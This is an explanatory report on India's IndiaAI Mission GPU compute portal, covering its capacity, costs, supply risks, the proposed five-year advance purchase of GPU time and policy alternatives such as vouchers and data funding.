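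Grok 4's training run was still the largest Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, a year after the model's release. Most companies don't say how much computing they use, so the leading models of late 2026 may well have used far more. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Nobody can use those 12,896 GPUs together, which is a bigger obstacle to the 90-day run than money. The run would take 2.8 crore GPU-hours and cost about ₹426 crore at the on-demand L1 price of ₹153 per GPU-hour, which is less than a tenth of the compute pillar's outlay.

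### Why the GPUs can't work as one machine

The mission has many clusters of very different sizes, in different companies' data centres. A cluster is a group of machines with fast links that let them share a job. *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*, an article on the website of India's accountancy institute (ICAI), describes the whole scheme as "one of the world's most robust public-sector AI clusters".

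The links matter because GPUs have to share their results at every step of training. Each GPU, or group of GPUs, processes a different batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The GPUs then combine their results so that they all start the next step with the same model. If one group is slow to send its results, the others have to wait.

One set of changes to a model with 105 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 210 gigabytes. Within a server, H100s can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second. A 100-gigabit line between two cities carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so sending one set would take about 17 seconds. Over 100,000 training steps, this would add almost 20 days.

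Engineers can reduce the delay by using faster lines, compressing the data or combining results less often. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, but it owned the chips, the buildings and the network between them. The Indian providers are competitors with different equipment, and a team would have to persuade several of them to connect their machines and keep them free for the same three months.

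The first-round H100s were spread across several companies from the start. Yotta had 8,192 and four resellers of Amazon's cloud had offered 2,400, according to CIO Insider. Several other companies shared the remaining 2,304. In 90 days, Yotta's H100s alone could do 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a twentieth of the number used to train Grok 4.

Yotta's 8,192 B200s are a better prospect. If Yotta has linked them as one cluster and no other customer is using them, they could do about 5.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in 90 days at the same 40 per cent efficiency, more than all the first-round H100s combined. IndiaAI's largest known allocation is the 4,096 H100s it gave Sarvam, half as many GPUs as Yotta's B200s.

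### Do other governments offer more?

Governments own little of the world's AI computing. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. India's scheme is large compared with other public schemes.

| Scheme | Computing | Who owns it | Main users | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI compute portal | 38,231 GPUs from 14 companies | Cloud companies | Researchers, start-ups, small firms, students and government bodies | At least 60% of the L1 price |
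| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s in Bristol and 1,024 Intel GPUs in Cambridge at its opening | Publicly funded, run by universities | Researchers and some companies | Free |
| EU AI factories | 19 centres built around public supercomputers, the largest with about 24,000 GH200s | The EU's supercomputing body and national governments | Researchers, start-ups and small firms | Mostly free |
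| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | No fixed number of GPUs | Federal agencies, universities and companies | Researchers and teachers | Free |

A GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation, so it counts as about one H100. The British scheme therefore started with roughly a seventh of the computing power India now offers. Britain plans to expand it twentyfold by 2030, which would put it well above India's current total.

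Jupiter, the German machine with 24,000 GH200s, has about half the computing power of all the Indian providers together. Because its GPUs are all in one machine, it is much better for training a very large model than the same number of GPUs spread over several Indian companies. Having them in one machine hardly matters for a hundred start-ups that need eight GPUs each.

India also differs in making users pay most of the bill. British, European and American researchers usually compete for free computing time, so those schemes have to turn good projects away when the machines are full, whereas India has thousands of idle GPUs. Free access for universities would bring India closer to the other schemes, and based on the published figures, the compute pillar could pay for much of it.

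Britain's experience suggests why a government might prefer to rent. A new government shelved an £800 million supercomputer planned for Edinburgh in 2024, then revived it in 2025 with up to £750 million. A state that buys its own machine has to find the money at the start, and a change of priorities can stop the whole project. The American pilot is closer to the Indian approach because it relies partly on cloud credits and other resources from private companies, but its size therefore depends on what they choose to give.

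The mission has greatly expanded public computing in India. The older National Supercomputing Mission had installed 40 machines totalling 68 petaflops by September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). Supercomputing centres normally quote speeds for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need. An H100 is rated at 67 teraflops on that measure, so the 40 machines together equal only about a thousand H100s.

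### Private data centres in India

Private companies are planning Indian data centres far larger than the mission's 54 megawatts. Most of the announced projects are still plans or building sites, and the companies describe them in dollars or megawatts, so it is hard to tell how many chips will run there and when.

Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. In December Microsoft said it would spend $17.5 billion in India by 2029, including on a new group of data centres in Hyderabad that it expected to open in mid-2026. In February 2026 Reliance promised about $110 billion over seven years and said the first 120 megawatts of capacity at Jamnagar, in Gujarat, would be ready in the second half of 2026.

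A gigawatt of chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would provide about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, about 26 times the mission's computing power. Google's hub is years from that size and may never reach it. Reliance's first 120 megawatts could support roughly three times the mission's computing power, but only if the company uses all of that capacity for AI chips, and data centres also house much ordinary computing.

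Smaller projects may make GPUs available sooner. The engineering group Larsen & Toubro is expanding a site in Chennai to 30 megawatts and planning another of 40 megawatts in Mumbai, according to NVIDIA, which supplies the chips and so has an interest in promoting the plans. E2E Networks is building a cluster of B200 GPUs at the Chennai site.

Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* (2026) reports that Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi. Even if these were no faster than B200s, they would have nearly five times the computing power of everything on the portal in March 2026. Yotta took until at least early 2026 to supply the 8,192 B200s it had promised the mission in May 2025, so its dates for a project more than ten times as large deserve some caution.

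Trade figures are better evidence that equipment is arriving. India imported $700 million to $1 billion of AI-related hardware a month in 2025 and more than $2 billion in April 2026, according to Basis Point Insight's *From Oil to AI*. The customs categories include some unrelated products and omit some AI hardware. Even so, the April figure is almost twice the mission's five-year outlay. Most new AI computing in India is therefore probably going to private data centres, and the portal is a small part of the market.

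### Could the United States cut off the supply?

Nvidia designed 82 per cent of the chips on the mission's list and Google designed 12 per cent. AMD, Amazon and Intel designed the rest. All five are American, so the US government can decide whether their most advanced chips may go to India, wherever they are made.

The United States came close to limiting India's GPU purchases just as the mission was opening its first bids. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the "AI diffusion" rule, which divided the world into three groups. About 18 close allies could buy freely, and countries such as China and Russia could buy almost nothing. India was in the large middle group, where each country would be limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027. Small orders did not count towards the limit, and trusted companies could apply for separate allowances.

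Many of the mission's chips were already in India and would not have counted towards the country's basic allowance under the rule. If providers had bought all of them under the rule, the chips would have used about nine-tenths of that allowance. Yotta's plan for Delhi would have needed more than four times the allowance, so the private expansion would have depended on special permission from the US government.

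In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. That left India roughly where it had been before, with most Indian companies able to buy advanced GPUs without a licence. Imports grew through the spring of 2026, which doesn't suggest that any limit was holding buyers back. Relations between India and the United States on technology had also improved. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI, and the two governments promised to increase trade in GPUs.

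None of this guarantees supply. One US administration wrote the diffusion rule and the next dropped it within four months, and India had little say in either decision. When the US Commerce Department withdrew the rule, it also warned companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. Business Standard has reported a plan to let the mission's providers rent spare GPUs to customers worldwide, and a provider that rented to such a developer could put its own access to new chips at risk.

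Prasada's remark that one country makes most GPUs points to a separate danger. An earthquake, a blockade or a war around Taiwan could stop deliveries even if the US government wanted India to have the chips. Production also depends on South Korea, which makes most of the fast memory in AI GPUs, and on the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

### Plans for an Indian GPU

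Ashwini Vaishnaw presented plans for a GPU designed in India at the launch of the compute portal in March 2025, according to NE Herald's *Ashwini Vaishnaw launches AI Compute Portal* (2025). He had said earlier that year that India could have one within three to five years.

The portal has no Indian chip so far. *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026) reported that the government had approved ten semiconductor plants by March 2026, but they would not remove the main dependence. TSMC makes the H100 with a process it calls 4-nanometre, which is far beyond the Tata plant in Gujarat. An Indian company that designed a competitive GPU would still need to have it made in Taiwan, or at one of the very few other factories that can make such chips.

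Software would be another difficulty, because most AI developers write programs that rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs. Google and AMD have spent years on alternatives but have far fewer users. An Indian GPU could still be useful for a narrower job, such as running trained speech models for government services, where the state is the customer and can choose the software. That seems a more realistic aim than replacing the H100 by 2030.

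### In what sense is the computing Indian?

The Indian government controls the terms of the scheme, including who gets a subsidy. An Indian team can train a model in an Indian data centre without sending its data abroad, as Sarvam did. If the United States stopped selling GPUs to India, the ones already installed would keep working.

The state does not own the chips, and its agreements with the first providers end in 2028 unless both sides extend them. The 1.1-exaflop system mentioned in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* could give the state a small machine of its own, equivalent to about 1,100 H100s if the speed is for 16-bit numbers, or half that if it is for 8-bit numbers.

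Control also varies between providers. Yotta and E2E are Indian companies with their own machines, and Indian courts can enforce their contracts. The six providers that appear to resell capacity from Amazon and Google account for about 30 per cent of the computing power on the latest list. Amazon and Google have to obey American law as well as Indian law.

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company. India did not recognise the sanctions. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. No cloud company is known to have cut off a user of the IndiaAI portal, but a project that depends on a foreign company's cloud runs a similar risk.

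A provider that owns its GPUs is safer from a sudden cut-off but still needs Nvidia for software updates and, before long, new chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so the H100s that Yotta installed for Sarvam in 2025 will probably need replacing between 2028 and 2031.

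## How is the scheme being expanded and changed?

The scheme has grown much more slowly than ministers promised. In February 2026 the government said another 20,000 GPUs would arrive within weeks, but by the end of June companies had added only about 6,850. The government also plans to take on more of the cost of idle machines. In October officials described a bidding round in which the government will buy five years of GPU time in advance. This purchase could cost more than the mission's entire computing budget.

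### Promises and deliveries

In late 2025, IndiaAI was preparing a fourth round of bidding. At least five companies new to the scheme had shown interest, and IndiaAI was willing to consider AI hardware other than GPUs. By early February 2026, MeitY was looking for 25,000 more GPUs, mainly Nvidia B200s, according to the Takshashila Institution.

Ashwini Vaishnaw announced on 17 February, at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, that the scheme would add 20,000 GPUs. Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026), the government's own account, says they would come "in the coming weeks", while Republic World (2026) reported that they would come in a week. Five weeks later, Jitin Prasada told parliament that the scheme had 38,231 GPUs, so none of the new ones had arrived.

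The scheme's procedures made the promise unrealistic. TelecomLive did not report on the fourth round's letter of intent, which sets out the prices companies must accept, until 28 April, ten weeks after Vaishnaw's speech. First-round companies had six months from that stage to install their machines. On the same terms, fourth-round GPUs would not have been due until about the end of October.

The total had risen to 45,000 GPUs by 29 June, according to a headline in Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026). IndiaAI's undated list of providers, which totals 45,081, therefore probably dates from June or earlier. None of the GPUs added since March were B200s. Ishan Infotech added most of the new GPUs but was not among the nine companies that passed the fourth round's technical stage, so most of the growth probably came from existing providers raising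 their commitments.

Some reports give a total of 62,000 GPUs, adding 24,000 to the earlier 38,000. The 24,000 may be what companies offered in the fourth round, since Yotta alone proposed 17,000 of Nvidia's B300s, the successor to the B200. If so, the 62,000 includes GPUs that companies have offered but not committed.

In July Vaishnaw told industry leaders in Hyderabad that India's computing capacity would be "augmented as it is the need of the hour", according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). The article does not report him giving a number or a date. Twelve days later Outlook Respawn reported that India was aiming for 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, but did not say who had set that target.

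| Date (2026) | Promise or plan | Known result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 25,000 more GPUs, mainly B200s | No new B200s on the latest list |
| 17 February | 20,000 more "in the coming weeks" | None by 25 March, about 6,850 by the end of June |
| 11 July | More capacity, with no number or date | No new total published |
| 23 July | 100,000 by the end of the year | 45,081 on the latest list |
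| October | 10,000 in a new bidding round | No result published |

The portal no longer looks able to reach the target of 100,000 GPUs. Even if companies had installed all 24,000 from the fourth round and another 10,000 from the October round, the total would be about 79,000. The total could be lower, because the October round may be the fourth round with new terms rather than a separate one.

The government could pass 100,000 GPUs on paper by counting private orders. In August Yotta said it would order 50,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). Yotta may offer some of them through the portal. But an order is an even earlier stage than "onboarded", and the official total included Yotta's B200s more than seven months before they were due to arrive.

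### What would five years of GPU time cost?

Under the first three rounds, the government did not pay for unused GPUs. In October an official told Business Standard that in the latest round the government would buy five years of GPU time from the successful bidders and pass it on to start-ups, researchers and others as they applied. The official gave example prices of ₹57 an hour for Intel's Gaudi 2 and ₹168 for AMD's MI300X.

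Five years is 43,800 hours, so 10,000 GPUs would provide 43.8 crore (438 million) GPU-hours. The table shows what those hours would cost at the official's two prices and at the fourth-round price of a B200.

| Chip | Price per GPU-hour | 10,000 GPUs for five years | Share of the compute pillar's ₹4,563 crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹57 | ₹2,497 crore | 55% |
| AMD MI300X | ₹168 | ₹7,358 crore | 161% |
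| Nvidia B200 | ₹290.70 | ₹12,733 crore | 279% |

Ten thousand B200s would cost more than the ₹10,372 crore outlay for all seven pillars. If the government spent the compute pillar's entire budget on new GPUs, it could pay about ₹104 an hour for each one. IndiaAI's register shows ₹1,326 crore in subsidies for existing users, and if they use all of it, the government could pay only ₹74. The L4, the L40S and the Gaudi 2 cost less than that, but they are small or ageing chips.

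The real cost could be lower. The official's prices are on-demand rates, and companies may charge less for a five-year order. Even with a 25% discount, though, 10,000 MI300Xs would cost about ₹5,500 crore. The government may also not plan to pay for every hour of every GPU. Business Standard describes the aim as ensuring "uptake for at least five years' worth of GPU usage", which could mean a guaranteed minimum. If the guarantee covered half the hours, the bill would halve.

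Another difficulty is that the mission ends in March 2029, but a five-year purchase agreed at the end of 2026 would run until late 2031. At ₹168 an hour, the government would owe ₹1,472 crore a year, nearly one and a half times the mission's budget for 2026–27. The government would need either a larger budget and a successor to the mission, or a much smaller purchase.

### How the risk moves to the state

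The purchase adds most to the government's bill when demand is weak, because the government must also pay for hours nobody uses. Suppose it buys all the hours on 10,000 MI300Xs at ₹168 an hour, and users continue to pay 60 per cent of the price for the hours they use, though the official did not say whether they would. The table compares the government's net bill over five years with its bill under the old terms, when it paid 40 per cent of the price for the hours people used and nothing for the rest.

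| Share of hours used | Government's bill, old terms | Government's bill, advance purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ₹2,943 crore | ₹2,943 crore |
| 60% | ₹1,766 crore | ₹4,709 crore |
| 22% (the rate in early 2026) | ₹648 crore | ₹6,387 crore |
| 0% | ₹0 | ₹7,358 crore |

If users ran every GPU all the time, the two systems would cost the same. At the rate of use in early 2026, the advance purchase would cost the government almost ten times as much for the same amount of useful computing. The companies would receive ₹7,358 crore from the advance purchase however much the GPUs were used, compared with ₹1,619 crore under the old terms at 22 per cent use.

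The government has good reasons to share some of that risk, because it has so far received something close to a long-contract price without signing long contracts. The official said guaranteed purchases would help companies attract investors, and a lender can value five years of government payments much more easily than a place on a list of approved suppliers. If payments began only when the GPUs were running, companies would also have a reason to install them quickly.

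The case for starting with 10,000 new GPUs seems weaker, because more than 20,000 of those on offer had no user in early 2026. The government could buy time on machines that companies have already installed, which would help the firms that took the risk first. If it buys new GPUs, IndiaAI will want to fill those before paying for time on others, and they could handle all the work that users were running on 7,418 GPUs in early 2026. Older providers could then lose most of their subsidised work.

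The government would also take on the risk that the chips become outdated. If rental prices fell by a fifth each year, a GPU that costs ₹168 an hour now would rent for about ₹69 in the fifth year, while the government might still be paying ₹168. It could limit the loss by agreeing prices that fall each year or by making companies replace old chips, but neither measure appears in the published details.

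A five-year commitment also weakens the case for renting. Ten thousand H100s would cost about ₹2,880 crore to buy at $30,000 each, and ₹6,701 crore to rent for five years at the L1 price of ₹153 per GPU-hour. The rent also covers servers, buildings, electricity and staff, so the real difference is much smaller. But a renter that has to pay for every hour loses the main advantage of renting, the ability to stop, and doesn't own the machines at the end.

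### Selling spare GPUs to the world

The other October change would let companies sell computing from their onboarded GPUs to customers anywhere, at commercial rates. It would mainly help providers from the earlier rounds, who have no guaranteed income. It could also affect how companies plan investments. In the fourth round, Yotta said its B300s would serve global clients as well as the mission.

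An official told Business Standard that companies could not offer foreign customers the L1 price because the government subsidises it. But L1 is the price before the subsidy, so a company that charged it abroad would not be giving away public money. The restriction may make little difference, because E2E Networks charges ₹155.90 on long contracts.

The two changes could conflict. If the government has bought every hour on a GPU for five years, the idle hours belong to the government, not the company. The officials did not say whether IndiaAI could resell them. If it can't, the newest GPUs could stand idle while companies rent out the older ones.

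### A machine of the government's own

The government has also ordered an AI computer of its own. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports a purchase order for a system of around 1.1 exaflops at the National Informatics Centre (NIC) data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi. NIC runs much of the government's computing. The report gives no price, supplier or delivery date.

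It also doesn't give the numerical precision. At 16-bit precision, the machine would match about 1,100 H100s or 490 B200s, and at 8-bit it would match half as many.

If the figure is a 64-bit speed, the machine would equal about 16,400 H100s. That is very unlikely, because at $30,000 each the chips alone would cost about ₹4,700 crore, more than the compute pillar's whole budget. The machine probably has a few hundred to about a thousand modern GPUs, which would be at most about 2 per cent of the computing power on the portal.

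A small machine could still be useful, because ministries may not want to put tax or health records on a private company's servers. The state will have to pay for the machine whether or not ministries use it, but the possible loss is far smaller than with 10,000 GPUs.

### Will there be a second mission?

In February, Vaishnaw also announced a successor programme, "AI Mission 2.0", which would launch soon and focus on research, development and innovation, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon* (2026). The government does not seem to have published a budget or launch date by early December.

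Outlook Business' *Explained*, which appears to date from mid-2025, said the government was looking to nearly double the mission's outlay to about ₹20,000 crore over five years, to subsidise more GPUs and bring more companies into the programme. Das and Aryan reported later that year that MeitY was not considering an increase. The advance purchase of GPU time could revive the idea, since it would be hard to fund from the present outlay.

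Officials expect private companies to pay for part of the long-term growth. In March, Abhishek Singh of MeitY said India might need 200,000 GPUs and described a mix of public funding and private investment, Convergence Now reports.

By November Vaishnaw was putting more emphasis on using AI than on building capacity. He wanted India to become the "application capital of the world", especially in farming, health care and education, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. He also said the government was still finalising its roadmap for an Indian GPU, 20 months after he presented plans for one at the portal's launch. A focus on applications would suit the GPUs India already has, since public services that answer questions all day need a steady supply of computing.

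### Vouchers for any cloud

Outside experts at the Takshashila Institution have proposed replacing the single portal with vouchers that users could spend on any cloud that meets common technical standards, including AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Indian providers. In return, users would have to publish the models and datasets they produce.

Vouchers would let a start-up begin work through a cloud service it already knows, without waiting for IndiaAI to assign it GPUs. The government would not have to guess which chips people will want in 2030. Cloud companies would still bear the risk of machines sitting idle, which the advance purchase would shift to the government.

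A start-up that needs eight H100s for a month would need a voucher worth ₹12.86 lakh, more than three and a half times the present subsidy, to pay no more on E2E's public monthly plan than on the portal. Vouchers could be restricted to clouds that charge the L1 price, but that would bring back much of the present scheme.

Someone would also have to decide who gets the vouchers, so the committee's review might simply happen earlier. Vouchers seem best suited to small jobs, where a delay harms the user a lot relative to the amount of money involved.

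The government could adopt the publishing rule without adopting vouchers. Takshashila says the portal does not require users to share models or data. A sharing rule would give taxpayers a lasting benefit. But a company that had adapted a model to a bank's private records could not publish it safely, and a start-up might turn down the subsidy rather than give its product to competitors. The government could instead apply the rule only to universities and the largest grants, which would cover most of the money and cause fewer of these problems.

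### A few strong teams, or a first grant for many?

Hari Balaji, a technology consulting partner at EY India, wants the subsidised GPUs to go to "a few deserving players", such as AI start-ups, university consortia and research laboratories. He said that scale "compounds disproportionately in the world of frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. Sarvam AI received 4,096 GPUs, enough to give 512 teams eight each. Many of those teams might have produced something useful, but none could have trained a model the size of Sarvam's in a reasonable time.

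However, the scheme already gives most of its subsidy to a few model builders, and Sarvam's first large model still lagged behind free foreign ones. Concentrating the subsidy further would not bring India level with the leading companies, because even the first-round H100s combined provide far less computing than those companies use.

Concentrating support on a few teams also makes a bad choice more expensive, and outsiders can't easily judge how the chosen teams are doing. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* says that Soket AI (spelled "Socket" in the article) was among the teams that launched models at the February summit, but the government's August list of examples leaves it out. If officials want to back a few teams, they could publish what each promised and delivered before giving any of them more support.

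Omprakash Subbarao, of the research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, prefers a system with several levels of access. Researchers working on AI safety and on software for many languages would get a basic allocation with little paperwork. Start-ups with publicly useful products would also get a first allocation and could earn more by showing results. He also wants teams that build foundation models to get commitments lasting several years, which the advance purchase could make possible.

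The first level would cost little. Suppose 1,000 researchers each received 1,000 free H100 hours, enough to run eight GPUs for about five days. At the L1 price, the government would pay ₹15.3 crore, about a third of 1 per cent of the compute pillar's budget. The work would use the equivalent of 114 GPUs for a year. Even if half the researchers achieved nothing, the government would learn a lot about which ones deserved more computing time.

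The higher levels would be harder to run because officials would have to decide what counts as a result, and a good research project may have little to show after six months. Teams that did well early could also keep getting larger grants while newcomers waited. Under Subbarao's priorities, researchers working on weather or proteins would be further back in the queue, though with so many idle GPUs there is little reason to limit the basic allocation to two fields.

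Balaji and Subbarao disagree less than it first appears. GPUs are not scarce on the portal, so a researcher's small basic allocation need not take GPUs away from a large team. Researchers and large teams would compete for money if the advance purchase used up the budget, but even then the basic allocations would be a very small part of it.

### Should the next rupee go to data?

Sahdev accepts that researchers and start-ups need subsidised computing but would spend any additional money on data. Computing gets cheaper with time, whereas some Indian data is disappearing, because nobody can record a language's fluent speakers once the last of them have died. The internet is also filling with AI-written text, and models trained on it tend to lose rare words and regional usage first. Stricter privacy laws are making new material harder to collect.

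He proposes that the government pay people to record languages that have little written text, with the speakers' consent, and keep the recordings publicly owned. It would also digitise court and land records, university theses and All India Radio's tapes, and decide who owns the data from public services such as Bhashini, the government's translation platform, which reportedly handled about 2.5 billion requests in 2026. People who ask for a translation have not necessarily agreed to let someone train a model on their words, so the rules on consent would have to come first.

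Subbarao similarly told Akshita Singh that "50,000 H100s will not save you if you have a thin training corpus". In the same article, Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer of the IT company Judge Group India, said good specialised data and experienced staff were larger long-term problems than computing. Nvidia's experiments with Indian-language training text support the general point about data, but the synthetic text that Nvidia plans to release could fill some of the gaps more cheaply than fieldwork. It would be least useful for the languages Sahdev worries about most, because a model needs real examples to imitate.

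A larger budget for data might not lead to much more work at first. The mission has been slow to spend money in general, and it is unclear whether the Datasets Platform has used its existing ₹200 crore. Still, data funding is small compared with the computing plans, as five years on 10,000 MI300Xs would cost 37 times the platform's entire budget.

At the July meeting in Hyderabad, industry leaders suggested "data trusts", in which universities would hold datasets for particular industries and let start-ups and researchers use them under agreed rules. Vaishnaw welcomed the idea and said a pilot could begin at the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad, Times of Oman reports.

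Subbarao also wants more researchers who can design new model architectures, prepare training data and study how models work. He argues that broad courses in AI literacy will not produce them. The mission supports 500 doctoral students, but training a researcher takes years, so new funding would do little to increase use of the portal before 2029. It could have more effect in any second phase, because each research group that learns to train models will probably use GPUs that are now unused.
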